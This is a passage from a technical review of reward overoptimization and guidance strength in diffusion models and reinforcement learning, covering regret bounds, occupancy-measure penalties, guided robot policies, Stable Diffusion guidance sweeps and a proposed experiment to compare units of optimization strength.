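- **Proxy error.** This part is e × (√C₁ + √C₂). C₁ and C₂ are the reciprocals of the base probabilities of the outputs that the proxy and the gold objective rate highest. The error e is the root-mean-square error of the proxy at λ = 0 and rises toward its worst error on any output as λ grows.
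- **Too few samples.** This part is 2R × √( ½·log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n) ), which falls as n grows.
- **Too weak a preference.** This part is log(C₂)/λ, which falls as λ grows.

Raising λ therefore reduces one source of regret and increases another, so an intermediate value can be best when the proxy is inaccurate. With an accurate proxy, plain best-of-n has the lower limit. The KL does not appear in these terms. Two settings with equal KLs can have different regrets, and so can two proxies at the same setting.

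The limit is too loose to predict actual regret. If the best outputs have a base probability of one in 10,000 under both scores, the proxy-error part is 200·e. With R = 1, that part alone exceeds the largest possible regret unless e is below 0.005. The limit stays finite as n grows, unlike the best-of-n limit of Huang and colleagues (2025), but only because it uses the proxy's worst error instead of its average error.

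Aminian and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another language model to judge quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, but it fell less when the choice was softer.

### States instead of actions

For systems that act repeatedly, the divergence between two policies' actions can be small while the divergence between the situations they lead to is large. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of diabetes patients in which a policy gives insulin. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at every moment, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but over time the patients' glucose levels leave the healthy range.

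The remedy is to compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states or state–action pairs they visit. The table shows the median gold score, in thousands, for each penalty at its best coefficient in the glucose simulator. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −74.8 |
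| KL between state–action pairs | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared between state–action pairs | −47.6 |
| Training on the gold reward itself | −43.4 |

In this simulator, whether the penalty compared actions or state–action pairs mattered far more than whether it used KL or chi-squared divergence. Neither penalty on actions improved on the base policy, while both penalties on state–action pairs did almost as well as training on the gold reward. The best choice was less clear in other simulators. Chi-squared divergence between states alone barely improved on the base policy in a traffic simulator, and KL divergence between states did best in a pandemic simulator.

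The total KL over all decisions, like the average, doesn't show whether the changes cancel out or push the system steadily in one direction.

Comparing states doesn't help with a chatbot that gives a single answer, because it is then equivalent to comparing actions. The two differ once a model holds a conversation or uses tools. State divergences also lack a simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them by training a second network to tell the two policies' states apart, which adds that network's errors to the measurement. State divergences also count changes that serve no objective, as action divergences do.

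### Win rate and proxy score

Win rate and proxy score don't measure changes that earn no reward. In the table of four changes, the pointless change of format leaves the win rate at 50% and the average proxy score unchanged.

Another advantage of win rate is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling the proxy doesn't change it. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how extreme a score is. The one-in-a-billion output raises win rate by half a percentage point whether that output scores 10 or 10,000. Win rate also changes little under strong optimization. It rises only from 99% for best-of-99 to 99.9% for best-of-999, although the second selects from a tail ten times as rare.

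The average proxy score changes with the rare output, and it was a better axis than KL for comparing PPO with best-of-n, but it has no natural scale. Dividing by the standard deviation helps only if the distributions have similar shapes. In the rare-output case, changing 1% of the outputs raises the average by 100 standard deviations.

Neither measure shows whether the proxy is still accurate. A developer can calculate both from gold scores instead, but then they measure the effect of the optimization rather than its strength. For example, a gold win rate of 60% can occur both before and after the gold score peaks.

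## Does raising guidance produce the same rise and fall as optimizing a reward model?

Raising a guidance weight often improves results up to a point and then makes them worse, and the curve can look much like an overoptimization curve for a reward model. The laws for reward models describe one cause of the fall, which is that the proxy diverges from the gold objective. A guided sampler can also fail because its samples don't follow the distribution that the weight defines, or because the network receives noisy inputs unlike any in its training data. The resemblance between the curves is therefore weak evidence that they fall for the same reason.

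### Guided robot policies

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applied guidance to simulated robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try new actions. A policy is the distribution from which the robot draws its next action, and the base policy here imitates the recordings. An action's advantage is how much more reward it should bring than the base policy's average action in the same situation. Their method, CFGRL, trains one network to generate actions both with and without a label that marks good ones, then combines the two predictions with a weight γ. The nominal target is

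target(a) ∝ base(a) · f(advantage of a)^γ

where f is any non-negative function that never decreases as the advantage rises. They prove that such a policy earns at least as much as the base policy on average, whatever the weight. The proof requires true advantages and exact sampling, and it doesn't show that a larger weight is better than a smaller one. It does give a useful check, because a guided robot that does worse than its base policy must violate one of those two assumptions.

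Performance generally rose with the guidance weight but sometimes declined beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think the declines occur because the policy moves too far from the recorded data.

The largest set of results comes from 24 tasks in which the robot has to reach a given goal, and the label is the goal itself. Compared with γ = 1, a fixed weight of 3 raised the average success rate on 17 tasks, left it unchanged on 4 and lowered it on 3. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The table shows two of the largest gains and two of the losses.

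| Task | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 1% | 13% | 37% |
| Maze with teleporters | 0% | 46% | 41% |
| Moving two cubes, from camera images | 0% | 10% | 7% |

A single guidance weight was too small for some tasks and possibly too large for others, even though all the tasks used the same network design and sampler.

### A label that leaves nothing to tilt

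Another set of experiments used a simpler label, which is 1 if a learned critic (a network that predicts future reward) gives the action a non-negative advantage and 0 otherwise. The weight then has no effect on the exact tilt, as with image classes that are certain. The ideal policy is the base policy restricted to actions labeled 1, whether γ is 1 or 3. Frans and colleagues note this, and report that varying the weight still improved performance.

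The nominal tilt can't explain the rise and fall, because it doesn't change with the guidance weight. An inaccurate critic can't explain it alone either. Wrong labels would make the ideal policy wrong, but equally wrong at every positive weight, so an exact sampler would produce a flat line.

A small example shows how a sampler can produce the gain. Let an action be a single number with a standard normal base policy, let its advantage equal its value, and label positive actions as good. The ideal policy is the positive half of the bell curve, with a median of 0.67. Once the noise has variance t, the label is no longer certain, and the probability that a noisy action x came from a good one is

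Φ( x / √( t·(1 + t) ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. This probability rises smoothly with x, so its logarithm has a slope even deep inside the good region, and guidance follows that slope. With exact scores and very small steps, the deterministic sampler gives the correct median of 0.67 at γ = 1, but 1.38 at γ = 3. The robot's typical advantage doubles while the target stays where it was.

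The same push can also cause the later decline. In the example, about 2% of the base policy's actions are above 2, but the share rises to about 5% at γ = 1 and about 15% at γ = 3. A network trained on recordings of the base policy has few examples from that region, so its scores there may be poor, and so may the actions it generates.

Frans and colleagues also compared using one shared network for the labelled and unlabelled predictions with using two separate networks. The shared network generally performed better and degraded less at high guidance weights. Both designs have the same nominal target at the same guidance weight, so the difference must come from what the networks learned.

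### Planners and critics

Before CFGRL, Ajay and colleagues used classifier-free guidance for planning in Decision Diffuser (2023), which modeled whole sequences of states and needed explicit estimates of the return. In CFGRL, Frans and colleagues generate one action at a time, with a network about a hundredth of the size. The guidance weight also affects KL differently when it applies to each action instead of a whole plan, because per-action KL accumulates over an episode.

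Some methods follow the gradient of a critic. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic's gradient a fixed length, set by the amount of noise the sampler normally injects at that step, and mixes it with the usual random noise in a chosen proportion. Multiplying the critic's scores by 10 would therefore leave this guidance unchanged, but in an ordinary tilt it would have the same effect as raising λ tenfold.

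They also take two precautions. First, because critics tend to overestimate the value of some actions, they have theirs predict a range of possible returns and discard the highest predictions before averaging, which reduces error in the proxy. Second, they apply guidance only in the last few denoising steps. Earlier on, the network's guess at the finished action is still implausible, and the critic has never learned to judge such actions, so it could give a bad gradient even if it is accurate on every finished action.

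The robot samples without guidance when it acts, and the guided actions are training targets for the next version of the policy. The new policy's distance from the original then depends on the number of training rounds, which the guidance weight doesn't measure.

*CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the guidance weight automatically, using a measured divergence. It combines a fixed policy that explores with a trainable one that seeks reward. A weight of 0 gives pure exploration and a weight of 1 gives pure reward-seeking, so the method only interpolates between the two. It periodically moves the weight toward higher predicted reward, while keeping the combined policy at least a minimum distance from the purely reward-seeking one. It measures this distance as a path KL divided by the number of action dimensions, and takes the median over situations.

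On a simulated four-legged robot, adding this method to an existing algorithm raised the average return from −24 to 1,425 over five runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of controlling KL, because the added exploration policy also affects the return. The example does show that a developer can hold realised divergence near a chosen level and let the weight vary. The sampler's last step has no noise, so Ding, Liu and colleagues assign it an artificial variance when they compute the divergence, which limits how well their numbers apply to other setups.

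### Image quality at high weights

Jiang and Ma tested a range of guidance weights on three versions of Stable Diffusion, using 1,000 captions, one image per caption, and a deterministic sampler with only 8 steps. They scored the images with ImageReward and with the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption; higher is better for both.

| γ | Version 1.5: ImageReward, CLIP | Version 2.1: ImageReward, CLIP | XL: ImageReward, CLIP |
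|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50, 30.2 | −0.26, 30.5 | −0.35, 30.7 |
| 7 | −0.10, 31.3 | 0.13, 31.5 | 0.21, 31.8 |
| 11 | −0.03, 31.4 | 0.20, 31.5 | 0.16, 31.8 |
| 15 | −0.06, 31.3 | 0.18, 31.5 | −0.05, 31.3 |
| 19 | −0.18, 31.0 | 0.08, 31.3 | −0.38, 30.5 |
| 23 | −0.33, 30.6 | −0.09, 31.0 | −0.72, 29.5 |

As guidance increases, ImageReward rises and then falls in all three models. Among the weights tested, it peaks at 11 in the two older models and at 7 in XL, where it then falls much more steeply. The best weight also depends on the measure, since the Fréchet inception distance from real photographs is best at γ = 7 in every model.

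These curves look less like overoptimization when the two scores are compared. In overoptimization the proxy keeps rising while the gold score falls, but here the CLIP score falls too. In version 1.5 at γ = 23, CLIP is 30.64 and ImageReward is −0.33. Interpolating between γ = 3 and γ = 7 gives an ImageReward of about −0.33 at the same CLIP score. The images seem to lose caption match and predicted appeal together, passing back through nearly the same pairs of scores as at low guidance. This is only suggestive, because guidance tilts toward the model's own log( p(x|c)/p(x) ) rather than CLIP, and Jiang and Ma didn't measure that quantity.

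A test with more sampling steps gives stronger evidence. It kept the weight at 23 and changed only the number of steps.

| Steps at γ = 23 | Version 1.5: ImageReward | Version 1.5: colour saturation | Version 2.1: ImageReward | Version 2.1: colour saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.62 | 0.41 | −1.33 | 0.37 |
| 8 | −0.33 | 0.47 | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

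With 32 steps, both models score higher at γ = 23 than they did at any weight with 8 steps. Much of the apparent overoptimization at 8 steps was therefore numerical error from large steps under strong guidance. A decline might still appear with 32 steps, perhaps at a higher weight, but locating it would require a full sweep of guidance weights at that step count.

Colour saturation, by contrast, hardly changes between 8 and 32 steps and stays well above the 0.33 of real photographs. Using finer steps doesn't remove the excess, so it probably comes from the distribution that guided sampling approaches in the limit, from errors in the learned scores, or from both. In XL, ImageReward is already falling at γ = 11, but saturation doesn't exceed the photographs' level until γ is between 19 and 23.

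The diversity results are harder to interpret. Jiang and Ma generated 16 images for each of 100 captions and calculated the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different images among the 16. In version 1.5, the score fell from 6.5 at γ = 3 to 5.2 at γ = 11, as expected from a stronger tilt, but then rose to 5.7 at γ = 23. They attribute the rise to distortions that make bad images differ from one another. With 32 steps, the score at γ = 23 was only 4.5, which fits that explanation.

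The timing of guidance also moves the peak. Jiang and Ma compared four schedules matched for average weight, using version 1.5 and the same captions for all four. ImageReward peaked at an average weight of 7 when guidance applied only to a middle interval of the steps, at 11 when it was constant, and at 15 under a smooth schedule that is strongest halfway through. Under their own schedule, it was still rising at 23. A developer therefore can't tell from the average weight alone where the fall begins.

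### Guidance with a learned reward

Guidance toward an explicit reward allows a closer comparison with reward-model experiments, because the proxy is a separate network whose scores can be recorded. In *RadAG*, Jeon and Kim (2026) guided two sizes of the image generator FLUX.2-klein, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and evaluated the images with rewards not used for guidance. Their method uses the reward's gradient to alter the network's attention so that the predicted image scores worse, then extrapolates away from that prediction. The next table gives averages over 5,000 captions when the guiding reward was a predictor of aesthetic ratings. NoiseTilt and FreeDoM are competing methods, and RadAG+ is a stronger variant of RadAG.

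| Method | 4B: aesthetic score (target) | 4B: ImageReward (held out) | 9B: aesthetic score (target) | 9B: ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.29 | 1.071 | 5.40 | 1.207 |
| FreeDoM | 6.15 | 1.026 | 6.09 | 1.149 |
| NoiseTilt | 6.38 | 1.095 | 6.26 | 1.215 |
| RadAG | 6.52 | 1.107 | 6.62 | 1.223 |
| RadAG+ | 6.73 | 1.099 | 6.80 | 1.227 |

FreeDoM raised the target score and lowered ImageReward, a held-out score, in both models. NoiseTilt and RadAG raised the target score further without lowering ImageReward. The effect on ImageReward must therefore depend on how a method raises the target score, not only on how high it gets. FreeDoM also raised two other held-out measures of image quality, so a researcher who had used either one as the gold objective would have seen no harm.

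RadAG+ raised the target reward more than RadAG did on both models. On the smaller model, its ImageReward score was slightly lower than RadAG's (1.099 against 1.107), though still above the unguided model's. That could be the start of a decline, or noise. Jeon and Kim compare only one setting per method, and they tuned their own on separate captions, so we can't tell from their results where stronger guidance would begin to do harm. A predictor of human preference such as ImageReward can also miss the same flaws as the reward it is used to check.

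Takakura and colleagues did vary the strength in their blueness experiment. A modified version of their method, which penalises distance from the base model at every noise level, achieved better combinations of blueness and ImageReward than plain steepest guidance, so the same blueness could come with different losses in ImageReward. But blueness was never meant to estimate human preference, so a fall in ImageReward here is a side effect of pursuing a different goal, rather than a proxy drifting away from the gold score it was trained to predict.

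Some results that look like reward hacking can occur even when the reward has no flaw. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study the usual way of estimating reward guidance, which makes a few guesses at the finished image and inserts them in the formula for the exact tilt. They trace reward hacking to this approximation and find that it occurs even when the data are normally distributed and the reward is quadratic.

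A calculation with one guess per step shows the effect. Let the base distribution be standard normal and the reward −x²/2, which favours values near zero. The exact tilt has variance 1/(1 + λ). During sampling, let m be the expected finished value and v the uncertainty that remains about it. The pull toward zero is then proportional to

λ·m / (1 + λ·v) for the exact tilt, and λ·m on average for a single guess

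Using a single guess makes the guidance too strong by a factor of 1 + λ·v, and the error is largest when the image is still noisy. With a stochastic sampler and very small steps, the variance of the finished samples is (1 − exp(−2λ))/(2λ). At λ = 4 this is 0.125, compared with 0.2 for the exact tilt, and the KL from the base is 0.60 nats instead of 0.40. The result matches an exact tilt with λ = 7.

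In this example the proxy and gold scores are identical, so the extra push raises both. But the samples lose variety, so a second measure that depends on variety would fall. Dandapanthula and Boffi propose reducing the reward's scale during sampling to correct the excess push. They also identify the opposite failure, in which the estimate can't move samples to a cluster with higher rewards, and suggest using best-of-n to choose the cluster. A weight that is too strong within a cluster can therefore still be too weak to move samples between clusters. In the two-hump test by Takakura and colleagues, the usual estimate also sometimes missed the rewarded hump.

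### Three causes of decline

**Proxy error** occurs when the sampler produces the intended tilt, but the proxy gives high scores to outputs that score poorly on the gold objective. The scaling laws of Gao and colleagues describe this case.

Even with perfect scores from the network, the sampler doesn't produce the tilted distribution that the guidance weight specifies. Part of this sampler error comes from large steps and vanishes as the steps become finer. The rest remains at any step size, because at intermediate noise levels the guided scores aren't those of the tilted distribution with noise added. Sampler error can help as well as hurt, as the yes/no label example shows.

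Guidance moves a partly denoised image or action into a region where the network had little or no training data. The network's score estimates are unreliable there, so the finished output can be broken even if the proxy would have judged it correctly.

Proxy error and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, since Gao and colleagues also attribute much of the fall they observed to unusual answers. In their experiments, the reward model misjudges finished answers unlike its training data. In guided sampling, the generator can also make errors when its input is an unfamiliar, unfinished sample. Best-of-n avoids this second problem because every candidate is an ordinary, unguided sample.

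The causes also interact. A sampler that overshoots visits more unfamiliar inputs, and broken images can exploit a reward model that never saw any.

### Separating the causes

To test for proxy error, a researcher can repeat the sweep using the gold reward for guidance. Proxy error can't be the cause of any fall that remains. The opposite test keeps the proxy but removes guided sampling. The researcher weights each image in a large unguided set by exp(λ × proxy score) and calculates the weighted average of the gold score. This estimates what an exact tilt would achieve at every λ. If this average falls as λ increases, proxy error is enough to explain the fall. The number of images required grows roughly as the exponential of the KL, so 10,000 images can cover 9 nats at best and fewer in practice. Best-of-n on the same images gives a similar check.

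A test for sampler error should keep the network and the guidance weight fixed while changing the numerical method. Using more steps removes the error caused by large steps, as in Jiang and Ma's test. Reweighting and resampling the guided paths, as Skreta and colleagues do, reduces the error that remains. If either change moves the peak, the sampler partly determined its original position.

Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest cause to isolate because the true score is unknown for real images. In an artificial problem with known scores, a researcher can run the same guided sampler once with the exact scores and once with a trained network, and attribute the difference to the network's errors. For a real generator, a researcher could train several networks on the same data and measure how much their scores disagree along guided paths. A sharp rise in disagreement just before quality falls would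 suggest, but not prove, that unfamiliar inputs are the cause, since networks trained on the same data can make the same errors. Adding training data from the region that guidance visits and repeating the sweep would be a more direct test, but it would take more resources.

An easier first check is to plot the average proxy score against guidance weight. Strengthening an exact tilt never lowers this average, so a fall means that the sampler or the network has failed, regardless of the gold score. A rise doesn't show that both are working, because a faulty sampler can also raise the proxy score.

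### An experiment to compare the units

These results don't settle whether guidance weight, KL or proxy score is the best unit, but one experiment could. It would use several image generators, one gold reward and one proxy trained on a limited number of gold labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Researchers would run each generator at a range of weights, from no guidance to well past the point where the gold score starts to fall. They would record the gold score, proxy score and realised KL at each weight, then plot the gold score separately against weight, KL and proxy score. The best unit is the one for which the curves from different generators coincide.

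An explicit reward suits this design better than classifier-free guidance does. With classifier-free guidance, each generator has its own proxy, log( p(x|c)/p(x) ), so there is no common proxy score to plot across generators.

Which axis works best may depend on how the proxy fails. Take two generators whose proxy scores are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 3, and assume exact sampling. In one scenario, the proxy becomes misleading at a fixed score, perhaps because a certain level of contrast makes its scores unreliable. In the other, it becomes misleading once outputs are a fixed number of standard deviations above the generator's average, and so equally rare for each generator. The first generator's gold score peaks at a proxy gain of 2 in both scenarios.

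| Generator and scenario | λ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Proxy gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, either scenario | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation 3, proxy fails at a fixed score | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Standard deviation 3, proxy fails at a fixed rarity | 0.67 | 2 | 6 |

The peaks occur at the same proxy score in one scenario and at the same KL divergence in the other, but at different weights in both. They would occur at the same weight only if the score at which the proxy fails grew with the variance of the scores, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

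The generators start with different gold scores and have different room for improvement, so the position of the peak is easier to compare than its height. The proxy has to be poor enough to produce a peak within the range, because curves that only rise can look alike on any axis. For each axis, fitting a curve to all the generators but one and predicting the gold score of the one left out would be more objective than judging the plots by eye. The sampler, its noise setting and the number of steps should be the same throughout. Repeating the experiment with the gold reward as the proxy would show how much of each fall comes from sampling.

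None of the studies described here ran this experiment, though someone else may have. Jiang and Ma swept the guidance weight on several models but reported no KL. Takakura and colleagues have an explicit reward, a second score and two generators, and their path KL formula would supply the missing KL measurement. Ding, Liu and colleagues already compute a path KL during training, for robot actions. Jiang and Ma's results allow only a rough version of the experiment, with ImageReward as the gold score and CLIP in place of the proxy. The gap in ImageReward between the best and worst of the three models is 0.63 at γ = 23, but about 0.14 at a CLIP score of about 31.3 on the falling side of each curve. The models agree more closely at equal CLIP score than at equal guidance weight, but some of that agreement is automatic because both scores come from the same damaged images.
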